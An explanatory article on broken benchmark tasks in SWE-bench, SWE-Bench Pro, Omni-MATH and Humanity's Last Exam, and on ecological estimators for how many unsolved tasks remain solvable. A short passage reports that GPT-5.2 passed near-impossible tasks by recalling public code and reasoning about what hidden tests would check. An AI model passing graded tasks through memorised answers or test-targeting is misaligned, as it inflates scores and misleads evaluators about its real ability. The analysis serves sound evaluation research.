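# Broken benchmark tasks and estimates of what AI systems could still solve

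## What does it mean that nobody has solved a task?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Each task has instructions, a procedure that decides whether an attempt passes, and sometimes an environment to work in, such as a folder of program code. The result is usually reported as the percentage of tasks the system passed. After several teams have tried the same benchmark, there are normally some tasks that none of them has passed. Some of these are hard, while others can't be passed through skill alone because the answer key is wrong, the tests reject correct work, or the instructions leave out something the tests require. The score counts both kinds as failures and doesn't distinguish between them.

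A failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't solve a task, which is partly why people want to know how many of the unsolved tasks are solvable. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of a programming benchmark, was 2.7% with an early scaffold (the software that feeds a model files and carries out its commands) and 28.3% with another, CodeR. An elicitation team, which uses its own prompts, tools and budget to try to get the best performance out of a model, can therefore fail a task that the next team passes with the same model and a better setup.

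Forecasters have a related problem when scores rise slowly. In the six months before February 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a screened 500-task version of SWE-bench, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the models' progress had slowed or they were running out of tasks that anyone could pass. Safety decisions also depend on the answer, because a developer who mistakes a fault in the benchmark for a limit of the model may release a system whose abilities nobody has measured. In 2024 OpenAI was using SWE-bench as one of its measures of autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking catastrophic risks, and it looked for broken tasks because they made models appear less capable than they were.

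### The terms and the sum

A *task* is one item in a benchmark, with instructions, any environment, and a *grader* that decides pass or fail. The grader can be an answer key, hidden tests, or another model. A *run* is one attempt by one system at every task in the benchmark, and *pass@N* is the share of tasks passed at least once in N runs.

Pass@N can be well above the best single score because systems solve different tasks. In an early example, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, gave two models the files that each task's real fix had edited. Claude 2 solved 110 of 2,294 tasks and SWE-Llama 13b solved 91, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama did. Both models therefore solved about 38 of the same tasks, and together they solved about 163. Pass@2 for the pair was about 7.1%, compared with 4.8% for Claude 2 alone.

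An *unsolved* task is one that no run in the record has passed, for whatever reason. The word describes the record, and the list of unsolved tasks can only shrink as people add runs. Soundness, by contrast, belongs to the task itself. A task is *sound* if its grader credits correct work and rejects incorrect work, judged by what the instructions ask, and any other task is *defective*. A defective task is *impossible* if no one can pass it by correct work from the information given. Finally, a *reachable* task is a sound one that the systems and methods in the record have some chance above zero of solving. With these terms the remainder splits into three parts:

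> unsolved tasks = reachable but not yet solved + sound but beyond present systems + impossible

Benchmark results show only how many tasks are unsolved, not why. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are unsolved. Of those, 25 might be within reach of today's models, 5 beyond them and 30 impossible. More runs with today's models could then add up to 25 passes, better models could add 5 more, and honest scores could not exceed 470. But the same 60 could also include 5 tasks within reach, 50 beyond today's models and 5 impossible. More runs would then add at most 5 passes, while better models could add 50 more.

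The last term of the sum counts only the impossible tasks that nobody has passed. Somebody may pass one by luck or from memory, which takes it off the unsolved list. A defective task may still be possible to solve. Its grader may reject some correct solutions but accept others that a careful solver would find, or it may be so lax that almost anything passes. If such a task is still unsolved, it fits none of the three terms until someone repairs the grader, and then it belongs to one of the first two.

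### How SWE-bench grades a code change

The best-documented defects are in software benchmarks, and researchers have examined those in SWE-bench most closely. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs and request features there in posts called issues, and developers propose code changes in pull requests. The team started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without the developer's fix and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing.

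The system under test receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It returns a patch, which is a file of edits. The grader then restores the original code, installs it in a prepared environment, adds the tests from the developer's pull request, applies the system's patch and runs the tests. The patch must pass two lists of tests. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

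Every test on both lists must pass, and a test missing from the log counts as failed. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a patch fixing most of the bug scores the same as no patch.

Developers wrote these tests to check one particular change they had in front of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces many defects to this origin, since the tests were never meant as a neutral standard for every possible solution. The benchmark's builders ran the developer's fix against the tests, so each task has at least one patch that passes. When a SWE-bench task is impossible, it is usually because nothing in the issue or the code leads a solver to a passing patch.

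### Defects that block correct work

The simplest defect is a wrong reference answer. If the answer key for a mathematics problem lists 41 but the correct answer is 42, every correct solution fails, and a system passes only if it makes the same mistake or arrives at 41 by accident.

Hidden tests can go wrong more subtly by requiring a detail that nobody stated. The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. In the GitHub issue, *Use Python type hints for UML generation*, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the optional notes in Python code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The user gives a class whose constructor takes `a: str = None` and asks for something like `a : String` in the diagram. The issue names no function, but the developer who fixed the problem moved the logic into reusable functions in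 a utilities file and wrote tests for them. The test file begins by importing `get_annotation`, a name the developer invented for the fix. If a system solves the problem without creating a function of that name in that file, Python stops with an import error and none of the tests can run.

Guessing the function's name would not be enough. In a fork's copy of pylint's test file *unittest_pyreverse_writer.py*, the tests pass a particular part of the parsed code to `get_annotation` and read the `name` attribute of the result. For `a: str = None` they expect `Optional[str]`, but the user who wrote the issue had put `String`. A solver who followed the issue's example would therefore also fail on the type, although commenters under the issue had noticed that the example was off.

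The benchmark's builders, Jimenez and colleagues, tried to remove tasks whose tests call newly named functions, since solving them "may be an impossible task even for human developers". They filtered out tasks whose logs showed import or attribute errors before the fix, but pylint-4551 stayed in. It also survived the screening for SWE-bench Verified, in which three developers judged each task independently and OpenAI dropped any task that at least one of them had flagged as seriously flawed. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes an automatic pipeline for building such benchmarks, uses the term "error2pass" for tasks whose tests cannot run until the fix is in place, and recommends leaving them out because they can understate what a model can do.

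Sometimes the unstated detail is a piece of text. In scikit-learn-14520, a user notices that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether they are missing something. To pass, a patch must issue a deprecation warning in the exact words of the original fix, including two version numbers. The developers chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the system never sees.

Other tests check features that the instructions never requested. The task sympy-18199 is about `nthroot_mod`, a function in the algebra library SymPy. Given a, n and p, the function looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The task description reports one bug, which is that the function leaves out the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, 0 is a solution because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave remainder 0 when divided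 by 17. A solver can fix the bug by adding a check for that case.

But the pull request behind the task closed three issues, and according to its notes, the function now also supports composite moduli (non-prime values of p). The hidden tests cover all three issues, while the task description covers only the last. OpenAI reports that models often implement the described fix correctly but fail the tests for the other two issues.

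The instructions for sympy-18199 could just as well be called incomplete. OpenAI first labelled this kind of defect "wide tests" and later renamed it "underspecified prompts". The defect is a mismatch between the instructions and the grader, so rewriting either one would fix it. Misleading instructions go further than incomplete ones, because they point the solver toward behaviour that the tests reject. But a gap in the instructions doesn't always make a task defective, since a competent engineer can often resolve the ambiguity by reading the surrounding code. The AI agents that helped with OpenAI's later audit were given access to each project's files so that they could tell such cases from real omissions.

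The environment can also be at fault. A test may fail regardless of the patch because the machine has a different Python version or operating system from the one the test's developer used. If the failure is intermittent, the same correct patch can pass in one run and fail in the next, which makes an unreliable task look hard.

### Defects that let wrong work pass

A grader can be too weak as well as too strict. If the tests check only part of the requested feature, an incomplete fix passes and the task drops off the unsolved list, even though nobody has fully solved it. A *spurious pass* is one that does not show the ability being tested, whether it comes from a weak test, luck or memory.

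Screening has paid less attention to tests that accept wrong solutions than to tests that reject valid ones. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI asked reviewers to rate the severity of underspecified issues and of tests that would reject valid solutions. It gave them no scale for tests that a poor solution could pass, though they could report these in a free-text field.

Two kinds of defect push a count of remaining tasks in opposite directions. A defect that blocks correct work keeps a task unsolved however good the models become, so treating every unsolved task as room for improvement overstates that room. A weak test accepts incorrect work, which shortens the unsolved list, raises the score and makes the benchmark look closer to completion than it is. It may also produce a pass by only one team, which is a problem for estimators borrowed from ecology because they use the number of tasks solved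 only once or twice to estimate how many more could be solved. A single task can have both faults if its test requires a particular function name but barely checks what the function does.

### Impossible on what information?

The definition of an impossible task is based on the information given, but a system may have more than that. For example, `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and OpenAI concedes that some models might come up with it. Suppose that a run has a 2% chance of guessing everything the hidden tests require. Over 64 independent runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. With enough attempts, a task that nobody can pass by correct work alone may well be recorded as solved, and it would then look like a sound but very hard task.

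Memory is a more reliable way than luck to pass a broken task. SWE-bench uses public code, which can end up in a model's training data along with its release notes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, has tests that require a new parameter named `edit_only`. The task description does not ask for this parameter, so a solver with only the issue and the old code had almost no chance of passing. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that such a parameter had appeared in Django around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes the same situation in a successor benchmark, where some tests require the exact class names the maintainers chose, so a model must either guess the names or have memorized the code.

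The totals for SWE-bench Pro suggest that passes on broken tasks are not rare. In an audit assisted by AI agents, OpenAI counted 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, which leaves 531. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so at least 56 broken tasks had been passed if the audit's labels are right. Weak tests explain at most 30 of these, since the audit classified only 4.1% of the benchmark as having them. The other 26 or more had some other kind of defect. A model may have guessed or remembered the missing information, or the defect may have blocked some correct solutions but not others. The totals are not enough to tell these cases apart.

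## How many of the unsolved tasks turn out to be defective?

To find out how many unsolved tasks are defective, someone has to read their instructions, the grader and some attempted solutions. Several teams have done this for well-known benchmarks. The most relevant result is from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's reviewers found serious defects in 59.4% of the tasks that one strong model could not solve reliably. Other published rates range from 5.6% to 68.3%, largely because auditors chose their tasks differently and counted different things as defects, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the method used.

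### The first screening of SWE-bench

In 2024 OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 tasks, drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI engineers had labelled. The developers were not necessarily experts in the projects, but they had time to get to know the code. Three developers rated each task's issue and tests from 0 to 3, and OpenAI removed the task if any developer rated either one 2 or 3.

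By that rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. At least 31% must have had both faults, because OpenAI dropped only 68.3% of the tasks, including some that developers had flagged for other reasons. OpenAI chose 500 of the about 540 remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longest tasks as possible and drawing the rest at random.

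The 68.3% is far too high as an estimate of impossible tasks, because any one of three developers could reject a task, which increases the number of sound tasks rejected. If each developer independently rejected one sound task in ten, 27% of the sound tasks would be removed. OpenAI accepted these errors because it wanted to be confident about the tasks it kept, and it said the filter was probably overzealous.

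GPT-4o's results also suggest that many of the dropped tasks were possible. With the best scaffold, the model solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. If Verified's 500 tasks are typical of those that survived, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the dropped ones. Weak tests or memorization may explain some of those passes, but probably not all.

OpenAI checked whether scores rose only because the screening dropped harder tasks. It grouped the tasks by how long the developers thought a fix would take. Scores rose within the groups too, most clearly in the two easiest, which contained the most tasks. If the screening had removed only difficult tasks, scores within each group should have stayed about the same, so it also removed many tasks that models were failing for some reason other than the size of the job.

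### The tasks that o3 could not reliably solve

The screening also missed defects. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

The reviewers found material defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests required implementation details that the instructions did not specify. In 26 (18.8%), the tests checked for features that the instructions did not require, and 7 (5.1%) had other faults. The reviewers found no material defect in the remaining 56, so these are the best candidates for tasks that are simply difficult.

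OpenAI describes the 82 tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", which is a wider category than the impossible tasks defined earlier. o3 solved some of the 138 tasks in some of its runs, and GPT-5.2 has passed some that looked almost impossible, so the 138 tasks are not all unsolved.

The defect rate among tasks that no model has solved could be higher or lower than 59.4%. An occasional pass by o3 suggests that a task accepts correct solutions, so the tasks o3 never passed are probably defective more often than those it sometimes passed. Defective tasks also make up a larger share of the unsolved ones as better models solve the hard but sound tasks. But models can pass some defective tasks from memory, which removes those tasks from the unsolved group.

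The audit also had no comparison group of tasks that o3 solved every time. This matters less for a task like pylint-4551, where the import error is enough to explain why a correct solution fails. But when the fault is vaguer, such as an issue that doesn't specify how to handle one case, a reviewer may be right about the defect and still be wrong that it caused the failure, because many tasks that o3 solved every time might have the same kind of defect.

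The 82 defective tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Since o3 solved those reliably, few of them are likely to have tests that reject correct solutions, unless o3 had memorized the fixes. But an audit that starts from a model's failures will mostly miss weak tests, which accept wrong solutions. The true share of defective tasks could therefore be well above 16.4%, even if the audit caught nearly all the impossible ones.

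### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

After that audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose builders had used human reviewers to clarify ambiguous instructions and check the tests. By July 2026 it had also audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrawn the recommendation. An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways.

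In the first review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, inspected each flagged task. They could run the tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. The agents made several independent passes, and then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the second review, five software engineers examined each task. They judged it from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before reading the filter's analysis, and they sent disagreements for further review.

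| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Main fault is a weak test | about 30 (4.1%) | about 69 (9.4%) |
| All other faults | about 170 (23%) | about 180 (25%) |

The last row is the first row minus the second, which assumes that each task has one main fault. On that assumption, weak tests account for about 39 of the 49 extra tasks that the engineers called broken. The other faults are overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, all of which can make a correct solution fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, in which the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two. The two reviews found almost the same number of tasks with these other faults.

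The engineers and the agents agreed less on what was wrong with each task. Their categories overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels. This disagreement matters little for a count of impossible tasks when one reviewer blames a strict test and another blames a missing requirement, since both have noticed the same mismatch between the test and the instructions. It matters more when one reviewer considers the test too strict and another considers it too weak, because those defects have opposite effects on the count.

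The agreement is also weaker evidence because the reviews were not fully separate. Both covered only the 286 tasks that the filter had picked out, and the engineers could see the filter's analysis once they had formed a first opinion. Every task had gone through the filter, but neither review could count defective tasks that it missed, so the figures of 200 and 249 are also minimums.

An independent auditor who reviewed the whole benchmark reported in a forum comment that 15% to 24% of the tasks, or about 110 to 175, were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. The comparable figures from OpenAI's reviews are 170 and 180, just below and just above the top of this range. A forum comment is thin evidence by itself, but it gives some support to the view that around a fifth of the tasks prevent correct solutions from passing.

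Another auditor used Claude to check 100 random tasks and found that the most common fault was a test that was too lenient. The way each audit chose its tasks probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI filtered tasks using records of failed attempts, which are poorly suited to finding tests that let wrong work pass.

### Mathematics problems

Mathematics benchmarks have no hidden software tests, but they can still include problems that the grader cannot assess. Omni-MATH contains 4,428 olympiad-level problems. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician with PhD-level training went through the whole set twice. The revised version, Omni-MATH-2, has 647 edited problems (14.6%) and 247 tagged as non-standard (5.6%).

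The first figure isn't an error rate, since many edits only repaired typesetting or removed clutter. The tags are more informative. Of the tagged problems, 115 ask for a proof, although the grader looks only at the final answer. Another 61 had an image in the original competition, which the benchmark usually lacks. A further 54 ask for an estimate, for which the competition gave partial credit, but the grader compares the estimate with the exact value. The last 25 are empty, duplicated or otherwise unusable. (Some problems have more than one tag.)

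A missing image doesn't always make a problem impossible. In 33 of the 61 image problems, either the picture was unnecessary or GPT-5 made assumptions to reach an answer. GPT-5 replied to the other 28 that it did not have enough information. Ballon and colleagues checked these replies and found them right, but the benchmark's judging model, Omni-Judge, marked 27 of them as incorrect.

The 5.6% also leaves out most wrong answer keys, because nobody checked the reference answers systematically. Ballon and colleagues came across some when they compared Omni-Judge with another judging model, GPT-5 mini. The two disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 involved defective problems, 11 with a wrong or incomplete reference answer and 3 with an ill-posed question.

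One of those problems asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But 9 and 2 also work, since 9 × 2 − 1 is 17 and 9² + 2² is 85, which is 5 × 17. A solution that includes every pair therefore doesn't match the reference answer. The rate of 14 in 100 applies only to answers that the two judging models disputed, so it can't be applied to the other problems.

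Omni-Judge was a larger source of error. It was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements the mathematicians examined, excluding those over faulty problems, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. In one case it rejected a correct answer because the fraction was in a different form from the reference. A problem with a clear statement and a correct reference answer can therefore still be defective if the judge marks correct answers wrong.

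Judging errors also seem to affect hard problems more. One model scored 3.3 percentage points lower under Omni-Judge than under GPT-5 mini on the easiest quarter of the problems, and 12 points lower on the hardest quarter. Some of the problems that look hardest may look that way partly because of judging errors.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Estimates of the error rate differ most for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. In 2025, the research laboratory FutureHouse checked the biology and chemistry questions using human reviewers and AI tools. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

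The benchmark's builders reached lower figures. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rose to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer dissented. The choice of rule therefore accounts for much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's. A disputed answer may also be correct, since the dissenting reviewer may be mistaken.

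Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba later tried to sort the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately, and models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then weighed the evidence. The team accepted 668 questions without changes. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the faulty questions that looked fixable, and 1,143 revised questions entered the benchmark after a further check. The remaining 689 stayed in an "uncertain" group.

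The 1,143 revised questions are 46% of the benchmark, but that includes questions in which only the explanation was wrong. Graders ignore the explanation, so those errors don't affect scores. The published results allow a rough estimate of how many questions had errors that do affect scores. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 percentage points on text questions whose wording or answer changed, and by 10.0 points on all text questions. If nothing else changed, the questions with a new wording or answer must make up about 26% of the text questions (10.0 ÷ 38.0). The same calculation for six other models gives between 24% and 29%.

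One of the repaired questions is about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. The task is to give the share of the draft that the larger model should accept if both are the same model. The original key put the share below 1 because of small numerical differences between computer operations, so a model that understood the method would have failed the question. The revised key gives the theoretical answer, which is exactly 1.

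Zhai and colleagues classed 689 questions, or 27.6% of the benchmark, as uncertain because experts could not agree on them, because they depended on an unusual assumption, or because the experts lacked the specialist knowledge to settle them. Uncertainty was especially common in physics, engineering and the humanities. It would be wrong to count all of these questions as defective or all of them as sound.

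### Why defects gather among failures

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are defective. A model passes 10% of the defective tasks, perhaps through luck or memory, and 85% of the sound ones. It fails 90 defective tasks and 135 sound ones. Although 10% of the benchmark is defective, 90 of the 225 failures, or 40%, are on defective tasks.

If the model improves until it passes 98% of the sound tasks, it fails only 18 of those but still fails the same 90 defective tasks. Defective tasks then account for 90 of its 108 failures, or 83%.

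| Pass rate on sound tasks | Failures on sound tasks | Failures on defective tasks | Defective share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 90 | 17% |
| 85% | 135 | 90 | 40% |
| 95% | 45 | 90 | 67% |
| 98% | 18 | 90 | 83% |

In general, let *d* be the share of tasks that are defective, *q* the pass rate on defective tasks and *p* the pass rate on sound tasks. Then:

> defective share of failures = d(1 − q) ÷ [d(1 − q) + (1 − d)(1 − p)]

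If *p* and *q* are equal, the defective share of the failures is *d*, the same as in the whole benchmark. Defects are concentrated among the failures only when models pass sound tasks more often than defective ones, and the concentration grows as models get better at sound tasks. Models pass tasks with weak tests more often than sound tasks, so those defects are concentrated among the successes.

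Humanity's Last Exam provides real numbers for the formula. GPT-5.2 answered 33.4% of the original text questions correctly, but only 14.4% of those whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues later repaired. If the repaired questions are 26% of the set, the model must have answered about 40% of the others correctly. The faulty questions account for about a third of its failures, which isn't much more than their share of the benchmark, because GPT-5.2 failed most of the other questions too. If a model answered 90% of the others correctly but still only 14.4% of the faulty ones, about three-quarters of its failures would be on faulty questions.

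The gap between 14.4% and 40% might be smaller if the reviewers had never seen how models performed. Zhai and colleagues sometimes re-examined a question because several strong models had failed it, which made them more likely to find faults in questions with low scores. Models also proposed some of the repairs, so the new answers may fit what models tend to produce. Neither point means the repairs are wrong. The other questions also include the uncertain group, which probably contains some defects.

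The way some benchmarks select questions raises the share that are defective. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues tested each submission on several leading models and generally kept it only if they failed. They logged more than 70,000 attempts and sent about 13,000 questions on to expert reviewers. A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter easily. If each attempt was a separate question, 5% had wrong keys, and all of those passed, they would number about 3,500, or 27% of the 13,000.

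The expert reviewers then had to find those errors. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round, and organisers or trained reviewers approved the final selection. The Decoder reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Such a short review may have improved the wording, but it was unlikely to catch an error in a solution that takes hours to work through.

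### Why the rate for a whole benchmark misleads

Applying a benchmark's published error rate to its unsolved tasks overestimates how many of them a better model could still solve. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the error rate is 10%, and a model that solves 98% of the sound tasks has 108 failures in total. Applying the 10% rate to those failures predicts about 11 defective tasks and 97 sound ones, but only 18 are sound. The forecast of remaining room is more than five times too high, and the overestimate grows as scores approach the benchmark's real limit.

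The figures for SWE-bench Verified show the same pattern. Reviewers found 82 defective tasks among the 138 that o3 struggled with, or 59.4%. Those 82 are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but applying that rate to the 138 would give only about 23 defective tasks. Applying 59.4% to all 500 would give 297, but nobody has shown that the 362 tasks o3 solved reliably have a similar defect rate.

To avoid both mistakes, auditors need to review the successes and failures separately. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, came close to doing this with a bioengineering benchmark of 380 multiple-choice questions. They took the questions that models answered correctly most often and least often, mixed them into a set of 40 and gave them to experts from other research groups. The experts could not see whether a question had a high or low success rate. This is useful because a reviewer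 who knows that every model failed a question may look harder for a flaw.

The experts flagged 21 of the 40 questions (52.5%) for revision or removal. Those 21 are 5.5% of the full 380, which is again a minimum because the other 340 did not go through this audit. The 52.5% combines the two extremes, so it doesn't estimate the rate among questions that models usually failed. Estimating that rate would require a separate count for each extreme.

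The defective share of the tasks that no system has solved can be higher than the share among a single run's failures, depending on how much the systems' failures overlap. Suppose three systems try the benchmark of 1,000 tasks, and each passes 85% of the sound tasks and 10% of the defective ones. If all three fail exactly the same tasks, 225 tasks remain unsolved and 40% of them are defective. If their failures are independent, only about 3 sound tasks and 73 defective ones remain unsolved, so the defective share is about 96%. Real systems fall somewhere in between, since they share some weaknesses and not others. Because the same three scores are compatible with very different defective shares, the auditors have to sample from the unsolved list itself to estimate the share.

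## How do unseen-species estimators predict what remains solvable?

Audits can show how many unsolved tasks are defective, but not how many of the sound ones today's systems could solve. One way to estimate that number from the record of passes alone is to use an *unseen-species estimator*, a formula from ecology that infers how many species a survey has missed from how many it found once, twice and so on.

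### Butterflies and Shakespeare

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species only once, 74 twice and 44 three times. In 1956 the statisticians I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin proposed an estimate: take the number of species caught once, subtract the number caught twice, add the number caught three times, and so on. For Corbet's butterflies, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on gives an estimate of 75 new species (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, *Estimating the number of unseen species*, 2016).

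Common species reveal little about what is missing because they are caught repeatedly. But if many species were caught only once, a good number of similarly rare species probably escaped. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, showed that the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about n₁ ÷ N, where n₁ is the number of species caught once and N is the number of animals caught. Statisticians call this chance the *missing mass*, and they call the formula Good–Turing because Good credited it to Alan Turing.

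The same method works for words. Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct and 14,376 appear only once. Good's formula gives the next word of a newly found play about a 1.6% chance of being new. Efron and Thisted estimated that a second, equally large body of work would contain about 11,430 new words, with a standard error of less than 200.

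They were much less sure about his whole vocabulary. They concluded that he knew at least 35,000 more words, and that no upper bound was possible. If he knew a million other words, each so rare that he would use it only once in a million times as much writing as survives, only about one of them would appear in the surviving works. The counts would look almost the same with or without the other 999,999.

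### From species to tasks

In a benchmark, each task corresponds to a species, each team or run to a sampling occasion, and each pass to a sighting. The resulting data closely resemble ecological surveys that record only whether each trap or plot contained a species, without counting the animals.

Suppose *m* = 6 elicitation teams try a benchmark of 200 tasks. Between them, the teams pass 120 tasks, which leaves 80 unsolved. The solved tasks include f₁ = 20 *singletons*, each passed by exactly one team, and f₂ = 16 *doubletons*, each passed by exactly two. The other 84 were each passed by three or more teams.

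Unlike an ecologist counting the species in a forest, the benchmark's builders have the full list of 200 tasks. But they don't know how many of the 80 unsolved tasks have any chance of being solved by systems and methods like those in the record. A task with no chance never gets a pass, so it adds nothing to f₁ or f₂. If every pass is genuine and no defect has hidden one, the formulas therefore estimate how many of the unsolved tasks do have a chance. The rest of the 80 are beyond these systems or impossible.

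### What one more team would add

A version of Good–Turing estimates how many new tasks another team would solve. Leaving out one of the six teams removes only the tasks that this team alone passed from the solved list. There are 20 of these singletons across the six teams, so the average loss is 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3 tasks. A sixth team therefore adds about 3.3 tasks to what five others have solved, and a seventh should add slightly fewer.

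The small difference between the sixth team and the seventh is a known feature of the method. Lee and Böhme (2024) note in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the original Good–Turing estimate is exactly right on average for a sample with one observation fewer. The difference is negligible with thousands of animals but can matter with six teams.

This calculation makes few assumptions about task difficulty, but it assumes that the next team is much like the earlier ones. It estimates only how many more tasks that team would solve, and the answer could be a few whether ten tasks are still solvable or seventy.

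### Two teams: capture and recapture

To estimate the total, ecologists have long used a method that needs only two samples. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then make a second catch and see how many carry marks. For two teams the formula is:

> reachable tasks = (tasks team A passed × tasks team B passed) ÷ tasks both passed

If team A can pass 42% of the reachable tasks, it should also pass about 42% of the tasks that team B passed. The share of B's passes that A also passed therefore estimates A's success rate, and dividing A's passes by that rate estimates the total number of reachable tasks. For Claude 2 and SWE-Llama, the two early models on SWE-bench, the formula gives 110 × 91 ÷ 38, or about 263 reachable tasks, which is about 100 more than the two had solved between them.

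GPT-4o later solved 16% of the same benchmark, or about 367 tasks. The estimate of 263 covered only the two earlier models and the way their testers ran them, so GPT-4o's result doesn't contradict it. But 263 was probably too low even for those models, because the formula assumes that every reachable task is equally hard.

Suppose instead that a benchmark has 200 reachable tasks, 100 easy and 100 hard, and that each team has a 90% chance of passing each easy task and a 10% chance of passing each hard one. On average, each team passes 100 tasks, and 82 tasks are passed by both, nearly all of them easy. The formula then estimates that 100 × 100 ÷ 82, or about 122, tasks are reachable. The two teams have already solved about 118 between them, so the estimate leaves only 4 more to solve, when 82 reachable tasks actually remain.

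The formula also assumes that the teams succeed independently. Two teams that use the same model tend to pass the same tasks, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If the teams specialise in different subjects, the overlap shrinks and the estimate can be too high.

### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao published a formula in 1984 that copes much better with unequal difficulty, and in 1987 she derived the version for repeated surveys. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, review both. For m teams, the estimated number of reachable tasks still unsolved is:

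> ((m − 1) ÷ m) × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

In the example this is 5/6 × 400 ÷ 32, or about 10. The formula follows from two simpler estimates.

The first is the number of unsolved tasks that another team would pass, which the leave-one-out argument put at about f₁ ÷ m, or 3.3. The second is how often another team would pass a typical singleton. The 16 doubletons provide 32 cases in which a team passed a task that exactly one other team had also passed. By the same kind of argument as before, another team would pass about 32 ÷ 5, or 6.4, of the 20 singletons, which is a rate of 0.32. If the unsolved tasks are about as hard as the singletons, there must be 3.3 ÷ 0.32 of them, or about 10. (Strictly, both steps use odds instead of probabilities, and odds of 0.32 to 1 are a chance of about 24%. The final answer is the same.)

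But the tasks that nobody passed are probably harder than those that one team passed. If their average pass rate were 0.16, it would take about 21 of them to yield the same 3.3, and at 0.08 it would take about 42. That is why Chao's formula gives a lower bound. Her proof holds however much difficulty varies between tasks, provided that all teams have the same chance of passing a given task and that their results are independent. The bound holds on average over many possible records, so a single record can still give too high a number by chance.

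Chao and Colwell also explain that the bound is close to the true number when the rarely solved tasks have roughly equal chances of being solved. The chances for easy tasks can vary widely, because three or more teams will solve nearly all of them and the formula doesn't use tasks solved that often. In the benchmark with 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, where the two-team formula failed, six teams would leave about 53 of the hard tasks unsolved on average. Chao's formula applied to the average counts gives 52.5.

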